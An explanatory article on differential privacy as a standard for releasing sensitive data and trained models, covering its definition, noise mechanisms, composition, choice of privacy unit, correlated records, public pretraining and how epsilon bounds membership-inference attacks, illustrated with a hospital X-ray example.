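# Differential privacy as a standard for releasing training data, and its limits

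## What published data and models leak, and what differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a publisher releases. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006, and Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have used it since. It is meant for people who want others to learn from sensitive records they hold.

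Suppose a hospital has one chest X-ray from each of 20,000 patients, all labeled by a radiologist, and outside researchers want to train diagnostic models on them. The hospital could train a model itself and publish it. It could publish synthetic data (artificial X-rays that resemble the real ones). It could scramble each X-ray with a random encoder, a neural network whose random weights it keeps secret, and publish the results with their labels. It could remove names and dates of birth and publish the images themselves. Or it could publish only statistics, such as the number of patients under 40 with pneumonia. Any of these releases can expose a patient, even if it names nobody.

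### What an attacker can learn

Membership inference is an attack that guesses whether a given record was in the data, which can do harm when membership itself is sensitive. Genetic studies of patients with a particular disease used to publish the frequency of each genetic variant in the group, but not individual records. In 2008 Homer and colleagues described a statistical test that could tell, from a person's DNA and these frequencies, whether that person was in the group and therefore had the disease. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by ending public access to the frequencies, according to Dwork and Roth's *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014).

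In attribute inference, an attacker who already knows that someone is in the data works out an unknown fact about them. Dwork and Roth give an example with two queries: how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. Each answer covers many people, but subtracting one from the other shows whether X has the trait. A hospital could try to refuse such pairs of queries, but a refusal can also reveal information, and if the query language is rich enough, there may be no algorithm to recognise every dangerous pair.

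Reconstruction recovers the contents of records from what the publisher released. For example, Census Bureau researchers rebuilt person-level records from the published tables of the 2010 US census (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy*).

Re-identification links a released record to a named person. The standard example is William Weld, who was governor of Massachusetts in the 1990s when a state agency released state employees' health records without names, addresses or social security numbers. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the Cambridge voter roll for $20. According to *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024), six people in Cambridge shared Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one lived in his zip code. Sweeney identified the governor's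 medical records and sent them to his office.

Stripping names from the X-rays would protect only against re-identification, and Weld's case suggests it wouldn't do that very well. It would not stop an attacker who can learn about a person without identifying their record. Dwork and Roth point out that if a neighbour visited an urgent care centre on a known day, and the centre's records for that day list only a few complaints, then the neighbour had one of those few.

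### The definition

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces a release, so no one can tell whether a table or model is differentially private without knowing how the publisher made it.

Call the procedure M, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

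Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from M's random choices, not from uncertainty about the patients. The definition means that the hospital would have been nearly as likely to publish the same output without any given patient's X-ray. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one X-ray can change the probability of any output, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so one X-ray can make an output at most about 10.5% more likely. Delta (δ) is a small probability by which the epsilon bound may be exceeded. The guarantee is called pure DP when δ = 0 and approximate DP otherwise. When ε and δ are both zero, the output cannot depend on the data at all, so it is perfectly private but useless.

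Authors define "neighbouring" datasets such as D and D′ in different ways. Some say neighbours differ by the addition or removal of one person's record, while others say they differ by the replacement of one person's record with another's. Replacement amounts to one removal plus one addition, so a procedure's epsilon can be twice as large under that definition. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) explains that the number of records is itself sensitive if people can join or leave. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, uses replacement and treats the number as public. Anyone comparing two published epsilons should check which definition each uses and whether a record is, for example, an image or a patient, since one patient may have several images.

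If δ is too large, the guarantee can become meaningless. A procedure that picks one of the 20,000 patients at random and publishes that patient's X-ray in full satisfies the definition with δ = 1/20,000. In the worst case, each record has a probability δ of being exposed, so a publisher with n records should expect δn exposures. Karmitsa and colleagues repeat the usual advice to keep δ far below 1/n. The examples below use a δ of one in a million, so δn is 0.02 for this hospital.

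Differential privacy multiplies by e^ε because the simpler alternative, a plain cap on the difference between the two probabilities, fails. Vadhan shows that no setting of such a cap works. If the cap is below 1/(2n), even replacing all n records, one after another, shifts the probability of any set of outputs by at most a half, so at least half the time the answer has nothing to do with the data. If the cap is 1/(2n) or above, it permits a procedure that publishes a random patient's record in the clear half the time. The multiplicative form avoids both problems, and adding a very small δ does little harm.

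Suppose an attacker knows every X-ray in the dataset except one. Roughly speaking, if ε is small, seeing the release changes her beliefs about that X-ray only slightly, no matter what outside information or how much computing power she has.

A differentially private release can still harm a patient. Dwork and Roth give the example of a smoker whose insurance premiums rise because the insurer learned from a medical database that smoking causes cancer. They don't count this as a breach, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him. Protecting him would require learning nothing about smokers in general, which would make the study pointless. Because DP keeps results nearly the same with or without any one person's data, it is also the wrong tool for anyone who needs to act on a particular person in the data, such as by finding a candidate for a drug trial.

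Differential privacy also guarantees less than some marketing suggests. It puts a bound on odds, and how much protection that gives depends on ε. NIST, the US standards agency, describes DP as relatively mature but short on standards, and gives the example of a vendor who might promise that its software makes re-identification impossible. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) is NIST's guidance for judging such promises.

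### Noise sized to one patient

An exact statistic cannot satisfy the definition. Suppose the hospital publishes an exact count of pneumonia cases, which is 812 with one particular patient and 811 without her. The probability of publishing "812" is then 1 if she is in the data and 0 if she isn't, a difference that no reasonable ε or δ allows. The procedure therefore has to be randomized. The amount of randomness needed depends on the statistic's sensitivity, which is the most it can change between neighbouring datasets. A count of patients has sensitivity 1.

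The Laplace mechanism adds noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density at x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). The publisher sets the scale b to the sensitivity divided by ε. Changing the true answer by the full sensitivity then changes the density at any output by a factor of at most e^ε, as pure DP requires. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 times the scale, or about 1.4 for a count at ε = 1. The published count is then within 3 of the truth 95% of the time, an error few readers would notice on a count of 812.

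The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from a bell curve instead. In the tails, the ratio between the densities for neighbouring datasets grows without limit, so this mechanism can satisfy the definition only with a δ above zero. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the usual variance, 2 ln(1.25/δ)/ε², which holds for a sensitivity of 1 and an ε of up to 1. At ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, the standard deviation is 5.3. Balle and Wang's exact formula from 2018, restated in *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026), lowers this somewhat, but Laplace noise is still clearly better for a single count.

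Gaussian noise becomes the smaller of the two once a release holds many numbers, because the two mechanisms depend on different measures of sensitivity, as *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains. Laplace noise scales with the L1 sensitivity, the sum of the absolute changes one person can cause, while Gaussian noise scales with the L2 sensitivity, the square root of the sum of their squares. If one patient can change a hundred counts by 1 each, the L1 sensitivity is 100 and the L2 sensitivity is 10.

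### Many answers from the same patients

Composition is the rule for how privacy losses add up over several releases from the same data. In the basic version, the epsilons add and so do the deltas. If the hospital wants to publish a hundred counts with a total ε of 1, each count gets an ε of 0.01, and its noise has a standard deviation of about 141. That much noise makes the figure of 812 pneumonia cases a rough guess and a count of 12 patients with a rare disease useless, but a count of 10,000 is still accurate to within a few per cent. This is why DP reduces accuracy much less for large datasets than for small ones.

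The table gives the standard deviation of the noise on each count when the total ε is 1 and one patient can appear in every count. The Gaussian column uses a δ of one in a million.

| Counts published | Laplace noise, ε split evenly | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 141 | 53 |
| 20,000 | 28,284 | 749 |

Gaussian noise grows only with the square root of the number of counts. Laplace noise can grow at much the same rate under the advanced composition theorem, which shows that the total ε for k releases grows roughly with √k if a little extra δ is allowed. Vadhan explains that this happens because some of the noisy answers will look like evidence that a patient is in the data and others like evidence that she isn't, and these partly cancel. For a hundred counts and the same one-in-a-million δ, the theorem reduces the Laplace noise from 141 to about 77. It holds even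 if the analyst picks each question after seeing the earlier answers. "Privacy accountants", software that tracks the running total, give even tighter bounds. They matter most for DP-SGD, the noisy method of model training, because one training run uses the data repeatedly.

Some long lists of counts need little noise. If the hundred counts cover a hundred separate age bands, each patient falls into exactly one, and the noise stays at 1.4 per count, or twice that if neighbouring datasets differ by replacement. Karmitsa and colleagues illustrate this property, called parallel composition, with the departments of a hospital, where it works only if no patient appears in two departments.

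Images are the opposite case. Suppose the hospital published only its average X-ray, at 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Every patient's X-ray affects all 50,176 pixel values, although swapping one patient's X-ray for another changes each value by at most 1/20,000. At ε = 1, the Laplace noise added to each pixel would have a standard deviation of about 3.5, several times the whole range from black to white. Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.06, which leaves a grainy but recognisable chest. Outside researchers would want the 20,000 sharp individual images, which depend far more heavily on each patient than the blurred average does and so would need much more noise.

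Publishers therefore treat the total ε as a budget, which they can split evenly among the answers or allocate mostly to the most important ones. Exceeding the budget loosens the bound gradually, with each further release.

Post-processing, meaning any use of a DP output that does not touch the original data, cannot weaken the guarantee. The hospital may round its noisy counts or change the negative ones to zero. An attacker may match them against voter rolls or attack them with software that nobody has written yet. The guarantee still holds because further computation can only sort the outputs into groups, and the inequality already holds for every group of outputs. The Massachusetts health records had no such guarantee, and one cheap outside dataset was enough to break their anonymity.

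Group privacy is the guarantee for several records taken together. A pure guarantee of ε for one record weakens to kε for k records. If some patients had come back for five X-rays and the hospital's guarantee had covered single images, those patients would have had a guarantee of 5ε. Approximate DP degrades faster because the standard bound also multiplies δ by k·e^(kε). At ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, the resulting δ exceeds 1 for groups of twelve or more records, so the bound guarantees nothing.

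### Why any useful release needs a budget

*Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003), published three years before DP was defined, ruled out many of the ways a publisher might avoid these problems while still releasing a great many fairly accurate statistics. The result concerns the answers themselves, so it applies however the publisher produced them.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) sets out the argument using a database of patients. The attacker knows some details about each patient, such as age and zip code, but not one secret bit, such as whether the patient has HIV. The attacker asks counting questions, such as how many patients of a given age and zip code have HIV, and the publisher answers each one with some error.

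In the cruder version of the attack, the attacker asks how many patients in each possible subset have HIV, then picks any assignment of HIV statuses that fits all the answers to within the permitted error. If each answer is off by at most 5% of the total number of patients, this guess is right for at least 80% of them. One of the subsets the attacker asked about consists of exactly the patients with HIV whom the guess marks as negative. The true count for that subset is its full size, while the count under the guess is zero. The answer can differ from each count by at most 5% of the total number of patients, so the subset can contain at most 10% of them. By the same argument, at most 10% are wrongly marked as positive.

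Nobody could ask about every subset of 20,000 patients, because that would take 2^20,000 questions, but Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient attack. It needs only about as many random questions as there are patients, and it finds the secret bits by linear programming, a fast, standard optimisation method. The errors must be well below √n, which is about 141 for this hospital. If the hospital answered some 20,000 random questions with errors that small, an attacker with an ordinary computer could recover nearly all the secret bits.

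In the last row of the table, Gaussian noise at ε = 1 for 20,000 counts has a standard deviation of 749, about five times that threshold. On these numbers, and leaving constant factors aside, DP adds only somewhat more noise than protecting statistics requires, though people often suspect it is excessive for that purpose.

In general, answering too many questions too accurately destroys privacy, which Dwork and Roth call the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery. Some kinds of question are exceptions. For example, a publisher can release a histogram under DP with errors far below √n, because each patient is counted in only one bar. But a publisher who wants to allow arbitrary questions has to limit either the number of questions or the accuracy of the answers, whether they use DP or any other method.

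A hospital that adds just enough error to defeat reconstruction could still release something quite unsafe. Cohen and colleagues imagine a publisher who picks half the patients at random and answers every question from their records alone. The statistics are fairly accurate, and an attacker can only guess at the secrets of the other half, but the answers can reveal everything about the half that the publisher picked. Membership inference can also succeed when the errors are well above √n.

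### Who adds the noise

Everything so far assumes the central model, in which a trusted curator holds the raw data and adds noise to the results. In the local model, each record is randomised separately before anyone collects it. OpenDP's *The Local Model* describes users who add noise on their own phones, which protects them even if someone intercepts the data or the collector is untrustworthy.

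Randomised response, the oldest local method, predates DP. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for asking embarrassing survey questions. In the common version, each person flips a coin and answers truthfully on heads. On tails they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 0.75, and someone whose true answer is no says it with probability 0.25. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A single answer proves little, but the surveyor can correct the total for the coin's known odds.

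But the accuracy is far worse. If 20,000 patients answered one question this way, the coin flips alone would give the corrected count a standard deviation of about 122. A trusted curator working at the same ε would add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3. Vadhan's general rule for estimating a proportion is that error shrinks with the number of people under central DP, but only with the square root of that number under local DP. *Accurate, private, secure, federated U-statistics with higher degree* (2026) favors central DP for this reason, since the parties then add one noise term in total instead of one each.

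The local definition of differential privacy is very demanding for X-rays, because it requires any two possible records to produce any given output with nearly equal probability. The released versions of a healthy chest X-ray and one showing a large tumour would have to look much the same, so researchers could learn only from averages over many patients.

Although the hospital is a trusted curator with all the raw images, it can still face the accuracy loss of local DP, depending on what it publishes. If it releases 20,000 altered X-rays, one for each original, and randomises each independently, then a DP guarantee for the whole release (with neighbours defined by replacement) is equivalent to a local guarantee for every image, and the loss of accuracy is the same. Central noise reduces accuracy less because it is added to something that already combines many patients' data, like a count,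 an average or the weights of a model.

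## Deciding whose information the guarantee covers

The definition of differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one item, and the publisher chooses what counts as an item. The publisher has to choose this unit of privacy before choosing ε. The hospital has one X-ray per patient, so protecting an image is the same as protecting a patient. Text is harder, because if the hospital trained a language model on its doctors' notes, a single patient might appear in dozens of them, and protecting each note would not be the same as protecting the patient.

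### The same epsilon under four units

Training software cuts text into sequences, which are blocks of a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words). A document is one whole text, such as a doctor's note. A record is one entry in the publisher's database and might hold everything from one hospital stay. The largest unit is the person, which covers all of someone's records.

Suppose a patient has stayed at the hospital three times, each stay produced two notes, and each note fills three sequences. For each choice of unit, the table shows the patient's overall ε when a single unit has ε = 0.5. It uses the group privacy rule, under which a guarantee of ε for one item becomes kε for k items, and ignores δ.

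| Unit of privacy | Items from this patient | ε for the patient | Most the patient's data can multiply the probability of any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 18 | 9 | 8,103 |
| Document | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| Record | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Person | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The hospital could truthfully advertise ε = 0.5 in all four cases, but under the first three units, people who contribute more data get weaker protection. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) argues for protecting whole users for this reason. In a hospital, the people with the most notes tend to be the sickest, so under those three units the sickest patients would tend to get the weakest protection.

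*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) applies the person-level version to text by treating two datasets as neighbours if they differ by all of one user's data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) gives two ways to do this. The publisher can keep only one text per user, which would discard five of this patient's six notes. Alternatively, it can keep several and adjust the privacy accounting, which means adding more noise for the same ε. Both require the publisher to know which texts belong to whom.

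According to *How to DP-fy Your Data*, most papers on differentially private synthetic text don't discuss the unit of privacy, which suggests that they protect single examples. Even a stated unit can mislead. In *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study that asked experts what a privacy label for DP should contain, one expert hoped a label would push companies to admit that their "user-level" guarantees cover devices. Someone with a phone and a tablet would count as two users, so their guarantee would be 2ε rather than ε.

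### One document, seven copies

VaultGemma is a language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) states the model's guarantee as an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google drew the training text from many sources and sampled the better ones more heavily, so the same document could enter the training data up to seven times. The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units.

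Suppose a short document went in seven times, with each copy inside a different sequence. Its ε is then 7 × 2 = 14. For δ, a somewhat tighter form of the group bound than the one above gives

δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ × (e^14 − 1)/(e^2 − 1) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

Including one sequence in training can make any output at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ. For the seven copies together, the limit rises to about 1.2 million times, and δ rises from one in nine billion to about one in 48,000. A bound that loose gives very little assurance that the model won't reveal the document.

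Seven copies is the worst case, but Google sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times. A short document included twice would have an ε of 4 and a δ of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is still a meaningful guarantee.

Long documents get a weaker guarantee because they fill several sequences even when they are included only once. An article of 5,000 tokens needs at least five, so its ε is at least 10. Once a document touches thirteen sequences, the formula gives a δ above 1 and the guarantee is meaningless. A document spread over two sequences and sampled seven times touches fourteen. Even a short document can be split across two sequences, because Google packed documents end to end before cutting them up.

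All these figures are upper bounds, so the true leakage may be far lower, and Google's own tests found no memorised text in the model. But the people who wrote the documents, or who appear in them, can't assume that the ε = 2 guarantee applies to them.

*From One Query to Many* (2026) finds the same gap in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model looks up documents before it answers. All the systems in its main comparison protect individual documents, so at ε = 10 per document, a patient with twenty records has only ε = 200. One of the systems has a δ of one in ten thousand per document. For a person with two documents, that δ rises to about 2.2, and a δ of 1 or more guarantees nothing.

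A larger ε can therefore be the stronger guarantee. *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022) describes Google's first launch of a language model with a formal user-level guarantee. Google stated it as ρ = 0.81 in zCDP, another measure of privacy loss, which the standard conversion turns into an ε of about 9.4 at a δ of one in ten billion. That ε covers everything from one user, whereas VaultGemma's ε of 2 covers a single sequence and rises to 10 for anyone with five sequences in the training data.

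### Facts about a population

Even a person-level guarantee with a tiny ε lets an attacker learn things about a person. For example, a smoker's insurance premiums can rise after a study links smoking to cancer. Dwork (2011) adds in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* that the same finding can help a smoker by leading her to join a programme to quit.

In the 1970s the statistician Tore Dalenius wanted a stronger guarantee, that a release should teach an attacker almost nothing new about any individual. No useful release can meet that standard. If an attacker knows that a woman is two inches shorter than the average for her country, publishing the average reveals her height, even if nobody measured her.

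For the hospital, this means that a model trained on the X-rays with DP could still diagnose people from new X-rays, as it was built to do. If an employer ran it on a job applicant's X-ray, the applicant might lose the job over a disease they had never mentioned. This would harm the applicant's privacy in the ordinary sense, even though DP had worked as intended.

### Correlated records

Smoking and cancer is an easy case, since few people think that a general medical fact belongs to one smoker. A population of ten people is a harder case. In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala imagine that Bob lives with nine relatives and that a very contagious disease has infected either all ten of them or none. An attacker asks how many people at Bob's address are ill. The true answer is 0 or 10, and at ε = 1 the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of only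 1.4. A published answer of 10 or more is e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely if the family is ill as if it is healthy, so the attacker learns Bob's diagnosis.

Withdrawing his record wouldn't have helped Bob, because the true answer would then have been 0 or 9 and the attacker would have reached the same conclusion.

Earlier exact releases can also tie records together, as Kifer and Machanavajjhala show. Suppose the hospital has already published the exact number of patients aged 1 or 2, the number aged 2 or 3, and so on up to 99 or 100. These totals don't reveal the number at any single age. The hospital then publishes a DP count for each of the hundred ages at ε = 1. By adding and subtracting the exact totals, an attacker can turn each noisy count into a separate estimate of the number of one-year-olds. The average of these hundred estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so rounding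 it almost always gives the exact number. The attacker can then use the exact totals to calculate the number at every other age.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala conclude that no method can both give useful answers and limit what attackers infer without assuming something about how the data arose. Others, including Mittal, Liu and Chakraborty, go further and say that DP itself assumes independent records. Their paper *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* reports an attack on data from Gowalla, a location-sharing social network. They inferred users' whereabouts by combining differentially private answers with information about who was friends with whom.

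Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of DP, objected in the comments under their post that the guarantee holds whether or not records are correlated. He wrote that it hides the data that comes *from* each person, not all the data *about* them. If a relative gives their genome to a database, people may learn about yours, but your own contribution isn't the cause. McSherry wasn't sure that hiding all the data about a person should count as privacy, since a study can show that smoking is probably bad for you whether or not it uses your data. He left open the ethical question of whether you have a right to suppress a relative's genetic data to keep your own secret. Mittal replied that in social, communication and genetic data, withdrawing your own record often fails to keep the secret, and that system designers apply DP to such data without noticing the difference between data from a person and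 data about them.

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, explain how both sides could be right about the mathematics. In their example, Ada and her son Byron are considering taking part in a survey about a genetic disease. Changing only Ada's entry in the database would change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, however closely related the two are. Changing Ada's genes before Byron's birth might also change his entry, so the bound would be e^(2ε). DP limits the effect of Ada's entry on the result but not the statistical association between her health and the result. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* confirms that an attacker's beliefs can change much more when data are correlated than when they are independent.

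McSherry is right about what DP guarantees, but that guarantee does little to protect Bob. A publisher who knows about the household can make it the unit of privacy. The noise on the count would then have a standard deviation of 14, and the attacker could no longer tell 0 from 10 with any confidence. This works for families at one address, but much less well for genes, which people share with distant cousins, or for friendships, which have no obvious boundary. Mittal and colleagues propose adding noise according to how strongly each pair of records depends on each other. But the publisher must know how strong that dependence is, and the method protects too little if the publisher underestimates it.

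### Secrets that several people hold

People write down each other's secrets, so an attacker may not need to infer anything from correlations when the data is text. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob later mentions it to Charlie. If the unit of privacy is everything Alice wrote, Bob's messages still contain her secret. Making each conversation the unit protects her exchange with Bob, but her secret also appears in Bob's conversation with Charlie, which is a separate unit.

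A dataset can contain the secrets of people who never contributed to it. In the Enron corpus, a public archive of the bankrupt energy company's messages, Brown and colleagues found an email in which an employee gave his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. A guarantee for each author protects the husband's emails but gives his wife no guarantee of her own. If he had sent the number once, his guarantee would have covered it in practice, but it would not have protected her if other people had passed the number on.

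Group privacy gives little protection to widely shared secrets. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, for about a year before publishing. If someone had trained a model on their emails with a person-level ε of 1, the guarantee for anything all of them discussed would have had an ε over 300. DP protects information less as more people repeat it, but the names of the journalists' sources remained just as sensitive however many emails mentioned them.

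Ideally, Brown and colleagues write, the unit of protection would be the secret itself, so that removing every mention of Alice's divorce from the training data would leave the model nearly the same. But someone would first have to find all the mentions, including Bob's question about custody of the children, which never uses the word "divorce". A secret-level guarantee would therefore give up DP's great attraction, which is that it protects any record without anyone having to decide what in it is sensitive.

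Their other objection is that DP ignores context. They rely on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. A crisis counsellor may tell the emergency services that a caller is in danger, but may not tell the caller's employer. DP cannot make this distinction, because it limits the influence of a message equally for every recipient.

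Mireshghallah, in *Differential Privacy*, illustrates the problem with four invented clinical notes. Two mention that the hospital's only CT scanner is broken. A model trained with DP tends to keep patterns that recur, so its synthetic notes might mention the broken scanner, which could identify the hospital. Another note says that a lumbar puncture requires local anaesthesia. This fact is harmless and useful to a medical researcher, but the model drops it because it appears only once. Four notes are far too few for real DP training, but the same thing can happen in a large collection. A photograph of three people raises similar questions, because it could count as one record or three, and it's unclear whose it is.

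*PIMENTO* (2026) proposes converting text into database tables and defining privacy on the tables, where a person's contribution is easier to isolate. That seems promising for clinical notes, most of which concern one patient. In Alice's case, the conversion software would still have to recognise that Bob's message is about her.

Brown and colleagues accept that training with DP protects individuals better than training without it. But they object to calling the result "privacy-preserving", and they think publishers should train language models for general use only on text that people intended to be public. That would rule out the hospital's notes. On a narrower reading, user-level DP is poorly suited to group chats but suits text such as search histories, where a person's secrets mostly stay in what that person typed.

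### Private fine-tuning on public data

Whatever the unit of privacy, the guarantee also doesn't protect data that the publisher leaves out of it. A hospital with 20,000 X-rays would probably take a model that somebody had already trained on web images (pretraining) and adjust it to the X-rays with DP (fine-tuning), rather than train one from scratch. Pretraining can greatly improve accuracy. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) compares results on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. Without pretraining, the best DP model reached 39.4% accuracy at ε = 8. After pretraining on four billion web images, another DP model reached 86.8% at ε = 1, about as good as the best model trained on ImageNet alone without privacy.

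Tramèr and colleagues object to calling such models private, because the web data gets no protection. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on its users' chats with an ε of 0.1. A user named Peter W. types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes it correctly. The company can reply that its guarantee covers only the chats, and that Peter once put his number in a public document. The company is fictional, but GPT-2 did memorise the real Peter W.'s number. Its training data also included words from people who never chose to publish them, in a long private chat about politics that someone had posted online.

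One reply is that the harm occurred when the information went online, not when someone trained a model on it. Tramèr and colleagues answer that gathering scattered personal details and making them easy to find does harm even if each detail was already public. Another reply is that publishers should explain what the guarantee covers. Tramèr and colleagues doubt this would work, since people already struggle to understand DP when there is only one dataset. Still, an explanation would clearly improve on an unqualified "trained with differential privacy", at no expense to the publisher.

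Defenders can also argue that the method works well. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports only modest losses of accuracy when researchers privately fine-tuned pretrained language models, and *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (2023) argues that for some tasks there is no good substitute. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the usual tests overstate how well the method works. In one common test, researchers pretrain a model on ImageNet and then treat CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, as the private data, although ImageNet already contains all ten categories. Sensitive data may be much less similar to web data. One large model trained on web images scored just 59.6% on a medical imaging test, slightly better than guessing.

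Later evidence is encouraging for the hospital, though. Berrada and colleagues pretrained on general images, fine-tuned with DP on two large collections of chest X-rays, and came close to the best non-private results. Tramèr and colleagues cite this work in an updated version of their paper, but note that it didn't include a model trained privately from scratch, so it's unclear how much of the success came from pretraining.

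Their third objection was that the best pretrained models were too large to run on personal devices, so users would have to send private data to a cloud service. They now acknowledge that there is much interest in small, capable models, which weakens the objection.

A publisher could avoid the dispute by pretraining on carefully curated data or on data whose owners had consented, if enough of it exists. VaultGemma's developers instead applied DP to pretraining, and they cite the criticism from Tramèr and colleagues as a reason. This would give Peter W. some protection, but only for each sequence. Tramèr and colleagues had warned that guarantees for single sentences are insufficient unless the developer first removes every repeat of a sensitive fact. VaultGemma's guarantee would not cover a phone number that appears on fourteen web pages.

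## Choosing epsilon and reading it as a chance of attack

After choosing a unit of privacy, a publisher still has to choose ε, and few people have an intuition for what ε = 2 or ε = 8 would mean for a patient. Bayes' rule converts the definition of differential privacy into a limit on how sure an attacker can become.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain patient's X-ray was in the data, and before seeing the release she thinks the answer is yes with probability p. Her odds are p/(1 − p). Seeing the release multiplies those odds by a ratio: the probability of that release if the answer is yes, divided by its probability if the answer is no. Pure DP caps this ratio at e^ε, so afterwards she can believe "yes" with a probability of at most

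p·e^ε / (1 − p + p·e^ε)

| ε | Starting from 50% | From 10% | From 1% | From 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 11% | 1.1% | 0.011% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 15% | 1.6% | 0.016% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% | 0.027% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% | 6.9% | 0.074% |
| 4 | 98% | 86% | 36% | 0.54% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% | 23% |

The limits hold even if the attacker knows every other record. They also hold for yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether she has pneumonia, provided that ε is defined for replacing a record rather than for adding or removing one.

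At ε = 1, an attacker who started at 50% confidence will still be wrong at least a quarter of the time. At ε = 8, she can be practically certain, and even a 1% suspicion can grow to 97%. Some procedures reach these limits. In the coin-flipping survey, where ε is ln 3, a "yes" raises an attacker's confidence from 50% to exactly 75%.

### Hits and false alarms

The same guarantee also limits how often an attack works. An attacker has to decide which outputs will make her say "this patient was in the data". Her false positive rate is the chance that she says so when the patient wasn't, and her true positive rate is the chance that she says so when the patient was. Putting her chosen outputs into the definition as the set S gives

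true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Differential privacy limits an attacker's true positive rate to at most e^ε × (false positive rate) + δ. Ignoring δ, an attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate can identify at most 2.7% of members at ε = 1, 7.4% at ε = 2 and 55% at ε = 4. The limit has no effect once it reaches 1, which happens at a false positive rate of 37% for ε = 1, 14% for ε = 2 and only 0.03% for ε = 8. Swapping the two datasets gives another limit, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − false positive rate), which stays below 1 at higher false positive rates but hardly helps. At ε = 8 and a 1% false positive rate, it allows a true positive rate of 99.97%.

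### Why one pair describes a procedure badly

Those figures assume that ε and δ are all anyone knows about the procedure, but the publisher usually knows much more. Gaussian noise satisfies the definition for many (ε, δ) pairs, with δ increasing as ε decreases, and each pair limits the attacker. A trade-off curve combines these limits by giving the lowest false negative rate any attack can achieve at each false positive rate.

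*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) describes a family of these curves with one parameter, μ. A procedure satisfies μ-GDP if membership inference against it is at least as hard as telling whether a single number was drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker's true positive rate is then at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + μ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from the bell curve centred on 0 is below x.

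For Gaussian noise, μ is the sensitivity divided by the noise's standard deviation. The hospital added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5.3 to its count of pneumonia cases to give ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, so μ is about 0.19. An attacker who accepts 10% false positives can catch at most 14% of members. The bound from ε and δ alone is 27%.

The gap is much wider at larger values. The table's conversions come from *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026), and its attack rates come from *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025). The third column follows from the inequalities above.

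| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Most true positives at 10% false positives, from the pair alone | The same, from μ | Most true positives at 1% false positives, from μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 25% | 15% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 74% | 22% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 98.9% | 39% | 9.2% |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 99.9% | 59% | 20% |
| 2 | 10 | 99.996% | 76% | 37% |

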